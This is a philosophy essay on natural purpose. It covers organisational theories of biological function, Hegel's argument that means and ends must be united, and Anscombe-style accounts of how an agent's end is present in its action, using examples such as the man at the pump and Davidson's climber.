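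4. Some of the new enzymes make fatty molecules for the membrane, and others help to build ribosomes or repair DNA.

An enzyme acts as a constraint while it speeds up a reaction, which takes about a thousandth of a second. While a ribosome is building the enzyme, which takes about twenty seconds, the ribosome is the constraint and the enzyme is the product. The enzyme therefore depends on the ribosome, and the ribosome depends on enzymes. A set of constraints has closure when each one depends directly on another member of the set and helps to produce another member, and the set does not divide into two sets that each have closure.

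The sugar is not part of this set, because the cell uses it up and does not make it. The cell needs a constant flow of energy and matter, so closure does not make it self-sufficient. The water cycle lacks closure of constraints because a cloud turns into rain instead of remaining a cloud while it guides the making of something else.

### How a need becomes a norm

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, try to derive a standard of success from this kind of circle. An organism has to work in certain ways or it will cease to exist, so they conclude that the conditions of its existence are the norms of its activity. On their account, a type of part has a function if it meets three conditions.

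1. It contributes to maintaining the organisation of the whole.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the part.
3. The organisation also produces other parts, which contribute in different ways.

The heart helps maintain the body by pumping blood, and the body maintains the heart. The body also has many other organs with different roles. Oxygen is useful to the body but has no function in it, because the body does not make it. The theory explains why a heart matters now without tracing its ancestors. Swampman's heart has no function on the selected-effects theory, but on this theory it would acquire one as soon as it was helping to maintain his body and his body was maintaining it.

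Eyes are a harder case, because a woman who goes blind usually survives. Mossio and colleagues answer that a body can maintain itself in more than one way. A sighted woman finds food and avoids traffic by looking, so if her eyes fail she will have to find another way to live. Once she has found one, nothing in how she lives depends on seeing, yet her doctor would still say that her eyes were not working properly. Mossio and colleagues can agree with the doctor, because they judge malfunction by comparison with a class of similar organisms. The standard then comes partly from how other people live, and not only from what she needs to exist.

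### A candle flame and a thermostat

A candle flame also helps to keep itself going by staying hot enough to burn, turning wax into vapour and drawing in fresh air. Mossio and colleagues accepted in 2009 that the flame is a self-maintaining system with closure, and so, by their argument, its activity has a norm. They denied only that its parts have functions, because everything in the flame contributes to a single pattern and no part makes a distinct contribution.

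It is strange to say that a flame falls short of a norm when a draught blows it out. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, more cautiously tie purpose to a network of constraints that depend on one another, and regard simpler self-organising systems as a controversial case. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) likewise classes candles and tornadoes with systems whose processes form a circle but whose constraints need not. Requiring constraints that depend on one another excludes the flame fairly well, since it burns up its wick and wax and cannot make new ones. But the 2022 article *On the naturalisation of teleology* objects that some non-living chemical reactions, whose products speed up their own production, still fit definitions of this kind.

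A simpler difference between a thermostat and a cell is that nothing in the thermostat makes or repairs the metal strip that constrains the heating, just as nothing in Kant's watch makes or repairs its wheels. A thermostat switched off in April will still be intact in October, whereas a bacterium whose enzymes all stopped working would soon fall apart. Montévil and Mossio make a similar point about computers, whose components do not disintegrate when the machine is taken apart.

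A household maintains its thermostat, and replaces it when it breaks, because the thermostat keeps the house warm. An organisational theorist could therefore say that the thermostat has a function in the household, although Mossio and colleagues leave artefacts for later work.

### Why self-maintenance may not be enough

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2005 that autopoiesis, or self-production, cannot by itself explain why anything matters to an organism. A cell either is producing itself or is not, so the definition separates life from death but not a thriving cell from a starving one. Suppose two bacteria each have enough reserves for an hour. As the sugar around them runs out, one carries on as before and the other turns towards a richer patch. Both produce themselves throughout the hour, but only the second responds to its situation as getting worse.

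Di Paolo called the missing ability adaptivity. An adaptive organism can detect that it is moving towards the limits of what it can survive and change what it does to move away from them. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) list adaptivity among the ideas that extend the original theory of autopoiesis, or perhaps depart from it. Bich's *Organisational teleology 2.0* (2024) makes a similar change to the organisational account. He thinks the account has concentrated too much on how organisms produce their parts, and bases purpose instead on how they control their internal workings and behaviour to maintain themselves.

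Real bacteria complicate the example. *Escherichia coli* steers by comparing the concentration of a chemical with what it was a few seconds earlier, and changes direction less often when the concentration is rising. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that mutants that could not digest the sugar galactose still swam towards it. So the bacterium responds to a sign of food, which need not reflect its own reserves. Di Paolo can still say that the mutant is making a mistake, because the steering usually helps such bacteria to survive. But then the standard comes from what usually happens, as it did for Boorse, rather than from the mutant's own survival.

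Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, build adaptivity into their definition of an agent. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be a source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions according to a norm. A bacterium acts when it turns its flagella (the threads that propel it) to reach sugar, but not when a current carries it along. In the full definition, the agent's organisation must also sustain itself partly through this regulation.

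A candle flame draws in air but does nothing different when the wax runs low. A thermostat regulates the heating, but its target temperature comes from the dial, and an engineer decides whether to count the heater as part of it. Barandiaran and colleagues think even very simple protocells, which are chemical forerunners of living cells, could be agents. On their view, a machine could be an agent without being alive, but it would have to be organised in the right way.

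### Salmon, bees and dying cells

Organisms do many things that do not keep them alive. Some salmon die after they spawn. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually tears its own body and dies. In a human embryo, the cells between the developing fingers destroy themselves, which separates the fingers.

The embryo is the easiest case for the organisational account because the dying cells belong to a larger body that produced them and benefits from their death. The bee could similarly belong to a colony that maintains itself. Mossio and Bich allow that some systems larger than an organism, such as ecosystems, might have closure and therefore purposes. But Montévil and Mossio require direct dependence, and on that basis exclude a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. A bee colony may not be more closely integrated than such a group.

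The salmon does not live in a colony, and Mossio and colleagues admit that its reproductive organs have no function in the individual fish, since they do not help to maintain it. They suggest that the organs have a function in a larger system that continues over generations, though they say nobody has yet worked out a full theory of such systems. In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011), Saborido, Mossio and Moreno argue that parent and offspring belong to one organisation extended over time, so the same definition of function covers both hearts and reproductive organs.

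This reply makes the definition uniform but weakens the claim that the end is the salmon's own. Young salmon do not maintain their parents. Reproduction counts as self-maintenance only because each generation of salmon produces another with the same organs. The account then relies on the history of the lineage, much as the selected-effects theory does. It is hard to see how the end could belong to the lineage either, because a lineage does not steer itself towards better conditions as a bacterium does.

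### Is staying alive an aim?

The word "must" can make the step from needs to norms look easier than it is. A heart must pump for the animal to live, just as a flame must stay hot to keep burning. To conclude that the heart ought to pump, we also have to assume that the animal's survival is an end. A critic can say that the organisational account takes this for granted.

Mossio and colleagues can answer that they did not choose survival arbitrarily. A bacterium has many effects, including slightly warming the water around it, but it is still there because it maintains itself, not because it warms the water. This is a good answer to Scheffler's problem of which of a system's many results is its goal, because it gives a reason to prefer one result, but it does not show that this result is a goal at all.

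Jonas denied that lasting a long time is what matters. If it were, he argued, there would have been no point in life's beginning, since a rock lasts longer than any animal. *A Matter of Time* (2026) also rejects mere persistence as a basis for agency, and requires a system to produce the constraints that allow it to keep acting. García-Valdecasas and Deacon add that an organism has to work against what would otherwise happen. A marble stops at the bottom of a bowl because it can roll no lower, but an animal stays alive only by keeping itself out of complete chemical equilibrium with its surroundings.

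Working against a natural tendency isn't enough to give a system an end of its own, because a refrigerator does that too. García-Valdecasas and Deacon therefore say that the state must have value for some entity that benefits from it. But the critic is asking whether a bacterium benefits from surviving or merely survives. Someone who accepts Maturana and Varela's earlier view can describe every way the cell's parts depend on one another and still hold that "good for the cell" is only our way of talking.

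A defender can point out that we say the same of dogs, and ask what makes the dog different. The obvious answer is that a dog can suffer. Weber and Varela respond by attributing a kind of subjectivity to every cell, but metabolism alone is weak evidence for that. Organisational theorists don't need cells to have subjectivity if they claim only that a cell can succeed or fail by a standard that nobody outside it set. Their account then explains how an end could belong to an organism better than it explains why staying alive is an end.

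### Goals that explain without causing

The philosopher of biology Denis Walsh does not try to derive goals from self-maintenance. According to Nahas, Walsh's ecological view is that goals explain what organisms do without causing it. When a bacterium reaches a patch of sugar, only its receptors and flagella cause the movement. The goal explains why the bacterium moved that way rather than another, since it would have gone the other way if the sugar had been on the other side.

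Walsh can therefore use the goal of spawning to explain why salmon swim upstream, without first showing that spawning maintains anything. This is an advantage over the organisational account. But we can also explain where a marble comes to rest by pointing to the lowest part of the bowl, without describing its path or treating that spot as a cause. Walsh needs a further reason to say that the salmon has a goal and the marble doesn't.

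Nahas sees the same difficulty. He thinks that the organisational account explains how a purposive system could physically exist but allows it too few kinds of goal, whereas the ecological view allows many goals but risks leaving unclear which systems have them. He suggests that an agent pursues a way of life, in which many activities fit together over its whole life cycle. A salmon feeds at sea, finds its way back to a river, spawns and dies, and each of these makes sense as part of how salmon live. A marble has no comparable set of activities to coordinate. This suggestion fits the salmon's behaviour much better than an aim of staying alive does, but biologists must still explain how its activities came to be coordinated.

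## Why did Hegel think that means and end must be united?

G. W. F. Hegel, writing a generation after Kant, reached an idea of life similar to that of organisational theorists, but he started from the use of tools rather than the chemistry of a living cell. He argued that if every end lay outside the means that served it, nobody would ever achieve an end, and so nothing would really be a means. He makes this argument in the teleology chapter of his *Science of Logic* (1812–16), and more briefly in *Part One of the Encyclopedia of Philosophical Sciences*. Scholars disagree about almost every step. Maraguat (2022), in *Hegel's Case for Means and Ends*, reports that some find no intelligible lesson in the chapter.

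### Mechanism, chemism and purpose

Hegel describes three ways in which objects can be related. In mechanism, objects push and pull one another, but each seems to be what it is without the others. When one stone knocks another aside, both are still stones. Hegel also calls rote learning mechanical, because the learner knows the order of the words but not what they mean.

In chemism, an object is what it is because of how it combines with others. An acid, for example, is an acid because of how it reacts with a base. The two react to form a neutral salt, and the process stops. It cannot start again until something from outside separates them.

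An end lasts through the process that achieves it. Hegel says that an ordinary cause turns into its effect, whereas an end is the same at the finish as at the start. Appetite is one of his examples. A hungry animal lacks something, eats and is satisfied. The food stops being a separate thing, while the animal goes on as before.

Hegel thinks each of these relations has a defect that leads to the next relation. McTaggart (1910), in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, rejects the step from chemism to purpose. In Hegel's account, chemical objects endlessly combine into a neutral product and separate again. McTaggart objects that endless alternation is not a contradiction. He also sees no reason why the principle that unites the two states should come to exist apart from both, let alone as an end. He is right, but the argument about tools does not need this step.

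### What "the truth of mechanism" means

Hegel calls purpose the truth of mechanism, but he does not mean that mechanical explanations are false. He accepts that physiologists can talk about levers and gravity, but thinks such mechanical relations are subordinate to organic ones in a living body. A healthy person digests a meal without noticing it, while someone with indigestion feels even a little food as a pressure on the stomach. Hegel takes this to show that mechanical relations become prominent when organic ones are disturbed.

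Hegel complained that Kant let investigators explain things by mechanical causes or by purposes, whichever suited the case, without asking which is true. He also criticized writers who looked for God's purposes in everything useful. He said that people who praise the vine for giving us wine may go on to praise the cork tree for giving us corks. He thought that mechanists at least try to understand nature from within.

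On a modest reading, Hegel means that mechanics explains how a ploughshare cuts the soil but not why a blade of that shape is in the field. Kreines (2024), in *True Purposes and an Outstanding Problem of Purposiveness in Hegel*, reads Hegel as making a much stronger claim, that without purpose, mechanical explanations would explain nothing. Maraguat's book *True Purposes in Hegel's Logic* also defends this stronger reading, and Kreines examines two of its arguments.

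One argument is that mechanical causes alone cannot explain why anything happens regularly. Kreines replies that the planets move regularly, and that Maraguat himself agrees their orbits serve no end. The other argument is that a mechanical part has no causal powers of its own, since what it does depends on the system around it. In a pulley, for example, gravity can make something rise. But gravity does this only by pulling down whatever is on the other end of the rope, so the example relies on the kind of power it was meant to eliminate. Kreines still thinks that Hegel held the stronger view, though he does not claim to have a full argument for it. What follows requires only the modest reading.

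### A farmer ploughs for bread

Suppose a farmer wants bread but doesn't have it yet. Hegel calls an end at this stage a subjective end. It is one limited want among others, in a world of soil, iron and weather that existed before it. Some readers conclude that the chapter is about human intentions, but Maraguat thinks that "subjective" means only "not yet realised", because Hegel's first examples are need and impulse. If so, animals such as the farmer's ox have subjective ends too.

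The farmer then takes up a means, which is both the plough and the activity of ploughing. The plough's iron would be the same in a sword or on a scrapheap, so its purpose comes from outside it. Hegel compares the means to the middle term of a syllogism. In "Socrates is human, humans are mortal, so Socrates is mortal", "human" connects the other two terms. The plough similarly connects the farmer's want with the soil, because he can control the plough and it is hard enough to cut the ground.

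Finally, the farmer carries out his end. The blade turns the soil, the seed grows, and he harvests the grain, grinds it and bakes a loaf. Every step happens by ordinary mechanical and chemical processes. His end has the same content when he lacks the loaf at the start as when he has it at the finish.

### The cunning of reason

If a farmer dug with his bare hands, the ground would injure them, so he uses a plough, and the blade wears down instead. Hegel calls this the cunning of reason. The iron and soil still act on each other according to the laws of mechanics, but the farmer arranges them so that the result serves his purpose.

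In a remark in the *Encyclopedia*, Hegel extends the idea to God, who lets people follow their own passions and interests while the outcome fulfils his plan and not theirs. The example of the plough does not support this extension. We know the farmer's goal because he can tell us beforehand and will try something else if ploughing fails, but nobody has such evidence about the course of the world.

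Hegel also says that "the plough is more honourable" than the enjoyments it provides. A family eats the bread, but the plough can be used again the next spring. He adds that people have power over nature through their tools, but are subject to it in their ends. A farmer cannot help getting hungry, but people have worked out how to turn heavy soil with a plough.

Hegel makes this remark only about limited ends, such as having bread to eat. Even so, lasting longer does not make a thing better. If nobody were left to eat, a plough in perfect condition would be worthless. The remark is more convincing as a point about knowledge, because the shape of the blade preserves a general method that other farmers can use for other crops.

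### Why the chain of means has no end

Hegel argued that if an end and an object are quite separate, something must connect them. But whatever connects them is another object, just as separate from the end, so it needs a further means, and so on without limit. For example, a farmer needs a plough, a smith needs a hammer to shape the plough's iron, and somebody had to make the hammer. The problem is more general than how tools are made, and it also arises between the plough and the soil.

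The chain also runs forwards. The ploughed field is material for sowing, the grain for milling and the flour for baking. Even the loaf, the apparent end of the process, is matter that someone has shaped from outside, and it becomes material for something else. Hegel says the same of a house, which seems to be an end compared with the builders' tools. Its beams and stones serve their purpose only by bearing loads and weathering until they wear out. He concludes that external purposiveness produces only more means.

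Hegel can accept that the chain stops when the farmer eats the bread and is no longer hungry, because eating, unlike the earlier steps, makes the bread part of the body that did the ploughing. That body can now plough again. So the chain stops when the product is no longer separate from what produced it.

The chain also leads back to the farmer's body, because he made his plough with other tools but did not make his hands. Kreines takes Hegel to argue that people can impose purposes on things only because their bodies are already fit for use, and that their bodies are fit because a living body has purposes nobody imposed on it. Saying that God designed our bodies would not help, because on Hegel's view a God separate from the world would also need some means of acting in it. Most believers would deny that an almighty being needs such means.

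The argument has a gap even if we leave God out of it. It shows that people must be able to use some things that nobody has made suitable for use, but a stone lying in a field fits that description and has no purpose. A hand differs from a stone because it grows in a body that it helps to feed. Hegel still has to explain why this relationship gives the body an end.

### How the end gets into the means

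Hegel's argument can be put in five steps.

1. An object is a means only if it serves something that is an end and not just a further means.
2. If the end always lies outside the object, every result is an object that something else has shaped from outside, and so only a further means.
3. In that case there are no ends, and therefore no means either.
4. But there are means, since farmers use ploughs to get bread.
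5. So there must be some process whose end does not lie outside it, because what it produces is also what does the producing.

In his last step, Hegel answers his own complaint that we look for an end and find only another means. He argues that if a process produces the means by which it works, then it reaches its end when it reaches those means. He adds that the object never had any real independence with which to resist the end.

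The second step is the weakest. A sculptor may want a finished statue for its own sake, and shaping the marble from outside does not make the statue a mere means. Hegel can reply that the statue is her end, not the marble's. That is true, but then the argument shows only that external ends always belong to someone or something other than the object, not that they are never achieved.

Someone could also reject the fourth step and say that purposes are only our way of describing what efficient causes do. On this view, people merely believe that they act out of love or a rational decision. Kreines quotes Hegel's contemporary F. H. Jacobi, who feared that philosophy was heading towards it. Hegel's argument does not refute this view, but if the argument works, it rules out the popular compromise of denying that organisms have purposes of their own while keeping purposes for human action.

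### Does an organism produce itself or its kind?

Maraguat sums up Hegel's solution as "the means is the end". On his reading, a process has an end of its own if its parts all produce one another, so that the whole keeps regenerating itself, and if it uses things outside itself to do so. Kant required the parts of a natural end to exist because of the whole and to produce one another, and he thought we could never know that anything met both conditions. Maraguat replies that if each part produces the others and exists only because they produce it, then it already exists because of the whole, however the process began.

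Maraguat compares this with Larry Wright's formula, which says that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hegel's version deals better with the leaking hose, which was a problem for Wright's formula, because the escaping gas prevents a repair but does not reproduce the break. The candle flame is as much a problem for Maraguat as it was for the organisational theorists, since it seems to meet his conditions too.

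Kreines gives more importance to an organism's kind. A new elm leaf has not yet done anything for its tree, so its own effects cannot explain why it grew. But leaves of the same type kept earlier elms alive, and those elms produced this one. According to Kreines, Hegel thinks that being an elm is what this tree fundamentally is, so when it produces another elm it produces itself. The kind then explains the leaf as a watchmaker's idea explains a part of a watch. It also sets the standard by which a leaf that has never worked is defective.

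Maraguat denies that Hegel counted reproduction as purposive, because the offspring is a different individual that is only more or less like its parents. On Maraguat's account, a part has an end if it exists now because of what it does now. That makes the defective leaf hard to explain, since it does nothing for the tree. Kreines explains the leaf easily, but his account requires kinds that make their members what they are, which are hard to reconcile with species gradually changing into others.

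In his 2024 article, Kreines raises a problem that he thinks may affect both his own earlier work and Maraguat's. If having a purpose just consists in parts causing one another, then ordinary causes explain purpose, and mechanism looks like the truth of purpose instead of the reverse. Hegel also rejected the view that we simply know purpose from our own activity, which he attributed to Schelling. Kreines expects that any solution will have to be radically idealist.

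### From life to cognition

In the chapter after "Teleology", Hegel describes how the parts of an organism serve one another, how it takes in what it needs, and how it reproduces. He then turns from life to cognition. An animal belongs to a kind, but it can only produce another single animal, which will also die. For Hegel, the kind exists as something general only in thought. In *Contra Teleology*, Thompson translates Hegel's conclusion as "the death of this life is the emergence of spirit".

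Maraguat takes this to mean that mind, like life, is a process that produces itself, though not in a mechanical medium. Learning is perhaps the clearest example. Someone who studies how wheat grows uses what she already understands to understand more.

Hegel intended the passage from life to cognition as a claim about how the concepts are connected. It would be a poor account of how thought began, because organisms reproduced and died for billions of years before any of them had the concept of a kind. Even as a claim about concepts, it depends on his view that a kind is not fully real until someone knows it, and the examples of ploughs and elms do not support that view.

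### Is Hegel's system teleological?

Thompson accepts that external purposes lead to internal ones, but denies that this makes Hegel's philosophy teleological. He calls a philosophy teleological if it explains the world ultimately by final causes, so that the end is present from the start, like a template, and guides what follows. Many people read Hegel this way. According to a student's notes on his history lectures, the first traces of spirit contain all of history, just as a seed contains the whole nature of the tree.

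Thompson thinks the *Science of Logic* gives a different account. On his reading, life in that book is a drive to become different. This drive produces individuals and then further individuals, and nothing settles in advance what life will become. Although Hegel says in the chapter on life that the germ is the whole living being, Thompson takes Hegel to be describing how things look to ordinary perception.

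Thompson has a harder time explaining other passages, such as Hegel's claim that in purposive activity "only what already exists comes into existence". He could answer that this claim comes from the chapter on teleology, before Hegel turns to life. His view is also closer to Maraguat's than it first appears, since both deny that an end exists before the process that realises it. Much of their disagreement is about whether to call a process teleological if it produces itself without following a template.

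### McTaggart's single system

McTaggart thinks that by "means" Hegel meant the parts in which an end is embodied. A sculptor would ordinarily call both her marble and her chisel means, but on this reading only the marble is one. The end is the unity of the system that the parts make up. In a good picture, for example, each detail is there because of its place in the whole, and we can only say what the scheme of the whole is by pointing to those details in that arrangement. This end is separate from any wish the painter has for fame or money.

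This lets McTaggart restate both regresses. If the end existed apart from its means, it would need some variety within itself, since nothing can be a completely blank unity. That variety would be a second means, from which the end would again have to be distinct, and so on. In the other direction, a realised end is just an object that embodies the end. A means is already such an object, so we never find anything further that could be the realised end. He concludes that end and means are two aspects of one thing.

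McTaggart admits that this is far from what people usually mean, because there can be no unrealised end and no inadequate means, and the realisation of an end need not be good for anybody. He calls Hegel's choice of terms "very unfortunate". He also argues that there can be only one ultimate end, the unity of the whole universe, so Hegel was not entitled to go on to speak of many organisms.

McTaggart's reading cannot account for a farmer who loses his crop in a drought, because the farmer had an end and failed to achieve it. The reading fits the singer's melody much better. But a melody can have this kind of unity without being directed at anything, so the unity is not enough for goal-directedness.

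### What holds without the idealism

Hegel's idealism is roughly the view that a thing is fundamentally its concept, meaning a kind or organising principle rather than a thought in someone's head. He relies on this view when he denies that objects have any real independence from the end, and when his argument moves from life to thought. The claim that all mechanism depends on purpose probably needs it too.

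The point about borrowed purposes does not depend on idealism. A plough is for ploughing because someone needs what grows in the field, and if that person's purposes were borrowed as well, we would have to ask from whom. We also do not need idealism to observe that a body rebuilds the organs it uses to feed itself. Kreines answers two common objections without relying on idealism. One is that the matter in an organism has no aims, but the brass in a watch has none either, and the watch still has a purpose. The other is that a species may have begun by chance, but someone who sees a watchmaker build a watch knows that the watch has a purpose without knowing how watchmakers came to exist.

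Gambarotto uses three forms of purpose from Hegel to order modern theories of function. The heart is an example of how such an ordering might work. If functions come from a designer's intention, the heart has one only if someone designed it. If a function is any contribution to a larger system, the heart has one, but so do the rocks in a river delta. If the part and the whole must also maintain each other, the rocks no longer have a function, because the delta does not make them, but a tumour's blood vessels still seem to have one.

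## How is a self-conscious agent's end present in its means?

Unlike a tree, a farmer can say what he is ploughing for. Philosophers of action disagree about whether this ability only lets people report their ends or also affects how closely their means and ends are connected. A leaf helps to produce the tree that produced it, but the eggs a cook breaks for an omelette do not help to produce the cook. If the omelette is already present in the breaking of the eggs, it must be present in some way that doesn't depend on this mutual production.

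The claim that it is present could mean any of three things.

1. The cook has the omelette in mind while she breaks the eggs.
2. Breaking the eggs is a stage of making the omelette.
3. The cook's own understanding of why she is breaking the eggs helps to make it the action it is.

A cook can have an omelette in mind without making one, as when she thinks about tomorrow's lunch while breaking eggs for a cake. An event can also be a stage of something longer without serving any end. When lightning sets fire to a house, the burning of the stairs is a stage of the house's burning down, but nobody has that as a goal. The boldest claim is that breaking the eggs is a means, and not just a stage, because the cook understands it as a means.

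### The man at the pump

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe counts an action as intentional if we can ask the agent "Why?" in a sense that calls for a reason. In her best-known example, a man is pumping water that he knows someone has poisoned into the tank that supplies a house. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, he says he is pumping water. He is pumping to fill the tank, and he is filling the tank to poison the people who live in the house.

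These are four descriptions of one action, since in these circumstances moving his arm up and down is poisoning the household. An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and, with the same blow, struck his father unintentionally.

Anscombe orders the man's answers so that each gives the intention behind the action described in the one before, and the last gives the intention behind them all. We can say that he has four intentions, or that he has one, to poison the household, which includes the others. His end is present in the movement of his arm in a strong sense, because a full account of what he is doing with his arm would mention that end.

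If we keep asking why he is acting, we reach an end that is again separate from the means. Suppose the people in the house run a murderous government, and he wants to poison them so that better people will take over. He is already poisoning them, even if nobody has drunk the water yet, but he is not yet putting better people in power, because that depends on what others do after the poisoning. There may be no sharp point at which such descriptions stop being true of what he is doing now. For example, one of his allies might say that he is overthrowing the government.

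The pump also clicks as the man works it. If he hasn't noticed the clicking, he can reject the question of why he is making that noise by saying he didn't know he was. But knowledge alone does not make an action intentional. Suppose he knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. If this is true, then according to Anscombe the poisoning is not intentional, because it is neither his end nor a means to it. She doesn't think he can settle the matter just by telling himself this. If he had connected the pump to the poisoned well that morning, when a clean one was nearer, we would have good reason not to believe him.

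### The shopper and the detective

In another of Anscombe's examples, a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if the shopper's list says butter and he comes home with margarine, his mistake is in the shopping, and it would be absurd to correct the list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

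A detective who follows a shopper knows what the shopper is doing by watching him. Anscombe thinks agents have a different kind of knowledge of their own actions, which she calls practical knowledge. A teacher writing on a blackboard need not read the words to find out what she is writing, although her pupils must. Anscombe takes from Thomas Aquinas the formula that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". In *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, Schwenkler explains that Anscombe was rejecting the traditional view that all knowledge passively reflects how things already are.

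The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* takes "cause" here to mean Aristotle's formal cause, in the sense that a statue's shape is a cause of the statue. If the man at the pump did not know that the water was poisoned, his arm would move in the same way and the people would still die, but he would not be poisoning them intentionally. Scholars dispute whether Anscombe also thought that practical knowledge helps to bring the action about. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on this part of her book, argues that she did. Practical knowledge plausibly has this role for the shopper, who puts butter in his basket because it is on his list.

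Some of Anscombe's followers argue for her view from interruptions. A woman writes half a letter, stops to cook a snack and then goes back to her desk. While she is in the kitchen, she is still writing a letter, although nothing she does there serves that end. The stages of the letter belong together because she thinks of herself as writing a letter, and that thought brings her back to her desk and guides what she writes next. In a burning house, by contrast, the spread of heat from room to room connects the stages of the fire.

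This is a good argument that her understanding holds the action together. It doesn't yet show that the understanding is part of the action, because an intention separate from her movements could also send her back to the desk.

### Why is the cook breaking eggs?

The American philosopher Michael Thompson points out in *Life and Action* (2008) that, in ordinary speech, we can say a cook is breaking eggs because she wants to make an omelette or because she is making one. He thinks the second explanation is more basic. It explains one thing she is doing by something larger that she is already doing, so it does not depend on the finished omelette.

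Saying that the cook is making an omelette and not a cake explains why she is using three eggs and no flour, and tells us what she will probably do next. The explanation is therefore informative, even though making an omelette just consists in breaking eggs, heating a pan and so on. It is harder to say what makes the explanation true when she picks up the first egg. Nothing in the kitchen yet distinguishes an omelette from a cake, so the difference must lie in her. Michael Thompson accepts that she has an intention, but treats intending as an early, incomplete form of the making, not as a separate state that triggers it.

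He also argues that every intentional action contains smaller ones. Suppose a woman pushes a stone eight metres to a wall. She pushes it the first four metres because she is pushing it to the wall, and the first two because she is pushing it the first four. If we can always divide the action this way, we never reach a first part that is a mere movement caused by a wish.

The argument is convincing for metres but less so for millimetres, because she surely does not think about the first millimetre separately. Michael Thompson could reply that she need not have picked out each part beforehand, as long as she would accept the same explanation of any part someone pointed out. That is a weaker claim about what she understands, but it may be enough for his argument.

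The philosopher Sebastian Rödl, in *Self-Consciousness* (2007), draws a stronger conclusion from Anscombe's work. An onlooker and the cook can both know that the cook is making an omelette, but the cook knows it by making the omelette. For Rödl, her knowledge and her action are therefore not two things, one of which causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his phrase for this, "spontaneous knowledge of material reality", and calls the thesis remarkable because philosophers have usually thought that people know only their own minds this way.

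Rödl also thinks that some ends, which he calls infinite, can never be used up. Once the cook has made her omelette, she has nothing more to do to make it. But a woman who walks to work for the sake of her health doesn't finish being healthy when she arrives. Her walk is already part of a healthy life, and so is tomorrow's. Such an end is more fully present in its means than an omelette is in a broken egg, and it resembles what Aristotle called a complete activity.

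Rödl argues that agents need ends of this kind. If the cook's only reason is that she wants an omelette now, that reason gives her no grounds to still want one in five minutes, when the pan is hot. He thinks something more general must unify her actions over time. This is plausible for a career or a friendship, but people finish many things on a whim, which only has to last until they are done. Anscombe also gives a reason for caution when she criticises an argument, which she attributes to Aristotle, that there must be one final end for everything a person does. Each chain of "Why?" questions stops when the agent says what is desirable about the thing she wants, but different chains can stop at different goods.

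### Does every action begin with moving one's body?

If Michael Thompson is right that every action has smaller actions as parts, there are no basic actions in the usual sense. A basic action is something a person does without doing anything else in order to do it. Raising an arm is the standard example. In *Teleology and Basic Actions*, Scholz (2022) argues that Hegel had something of this sort in mind when he wrote about ploughs and other means.

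Scholz matches each stage of Hegel's chapter with part of an action. The subjective end is like a command someone gives herself, such as to hurry if she still wants to catch the train. The means is her body, which she uses directly, without a further tool. The realised end is the event her movement brings about. Scholz's main evidence is a passage where Hegel says that a human being must first take possession of his body so that it can be the instrument of his soul.

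This lets Scholz deal with Hegel's endless chain of means. A woman opens a door by moving her arm, which lowers the handle, which draws back the latch. We can insert any number of further links, but each one only adds to the description of a single action. Her intention, her movement and the opening of the door are then aspects of that one action, which would explain why Hegel seems to identify the end with the means.

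Scholz accepts that a complete reading of the chapter must explain its connection with organisms as well as action. He suggests that people can use their bodies directly because a living body produces itself. Maraguat and Kreines could agree, since both think the chain of means leads back to a living thing. But Scholz's explanation of the unity of means and end is more modest than theirs, because the fact that one action has several descriptions does not show that the arm has an end of its own.

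Scholz also discusses an objection from the philosopher Douglas Lavin. An action takes time, so if it is intentional, the agent should know what she is doing at each stage. If raising her arm involves doing nothing else intentionally, there are no stages for her to know about, and Lavin concludes that she would not be acting intentionally at all. Scholz thinks a Hegelian answer would start from habit. Someone learning to write must attend to every stroke. With practice she stops noticing the strokes and thinks only about the words, but she can still control the strokes, since she will usually notice and correct a badly formed letter.

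### A desire, a belief and a movement

The main rival to Anscombe's approach is the causal theory of action, which the American philosopher Donald Davidson set out in 1963. Davidson agreed with Anscombe that one action can have many descriptions. Scholz compares Hegel with Davidson because Davidson wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". Hunter, in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, argues that Davidson and Anscombe held very similar views about agents' knowledge. But they disagreed about how a reason explains an action.

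Davidson thought that a reason consists of a desire and a belief, and that it explains an action only if it causes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Larry, who goes to a barber's shop because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He would also like a bottle of cream soda, which the shop sells, but that is not why he goes. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but on Davidson's view only the desire for a haircut explains it, because only that desire caused him to go.

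This challenges anyone who thinks that reasons explain actions without causing them. Some philosophers reply by asking what Larry would have done in other circumstances. He would still have gone if the shop had run out of soda, but not if the barber had been ill. This is a good way to find out his reason, but a causal theorist will ask what makes these facts about Larry true. The obvious answer is that his desire for a haircut is moving him.

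Davidson also answered the argument that an intention is too closely connected with an action to be its cause. A burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun is still separate from the burn. Similarly, breaking eggs might count as a step in making an omelette only because a certain desire and belief caused it. The omelette would then be present in the breaking only as something the cook had wanted and thought about. This is a strong objection to concluding that the cook's understanding is part of her action from the premise that it makes the action what it is. The best reply is that her understanding continues to guide her until the eggs are in the pan, whereas a sunburn, once formed, no longer depends on the sun.

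### The climber who lets go

Davidson raised the most famous problem for his own theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go and cause his hands to loosen, but he does not let go intentionally.

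Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In other cases, the deviation occurs after the agent has acted. For example, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman fired intentionally, but the climber did nothing intentionally when he loosened his grip, so the climber's case threatens the causal theory's account of what an action is.

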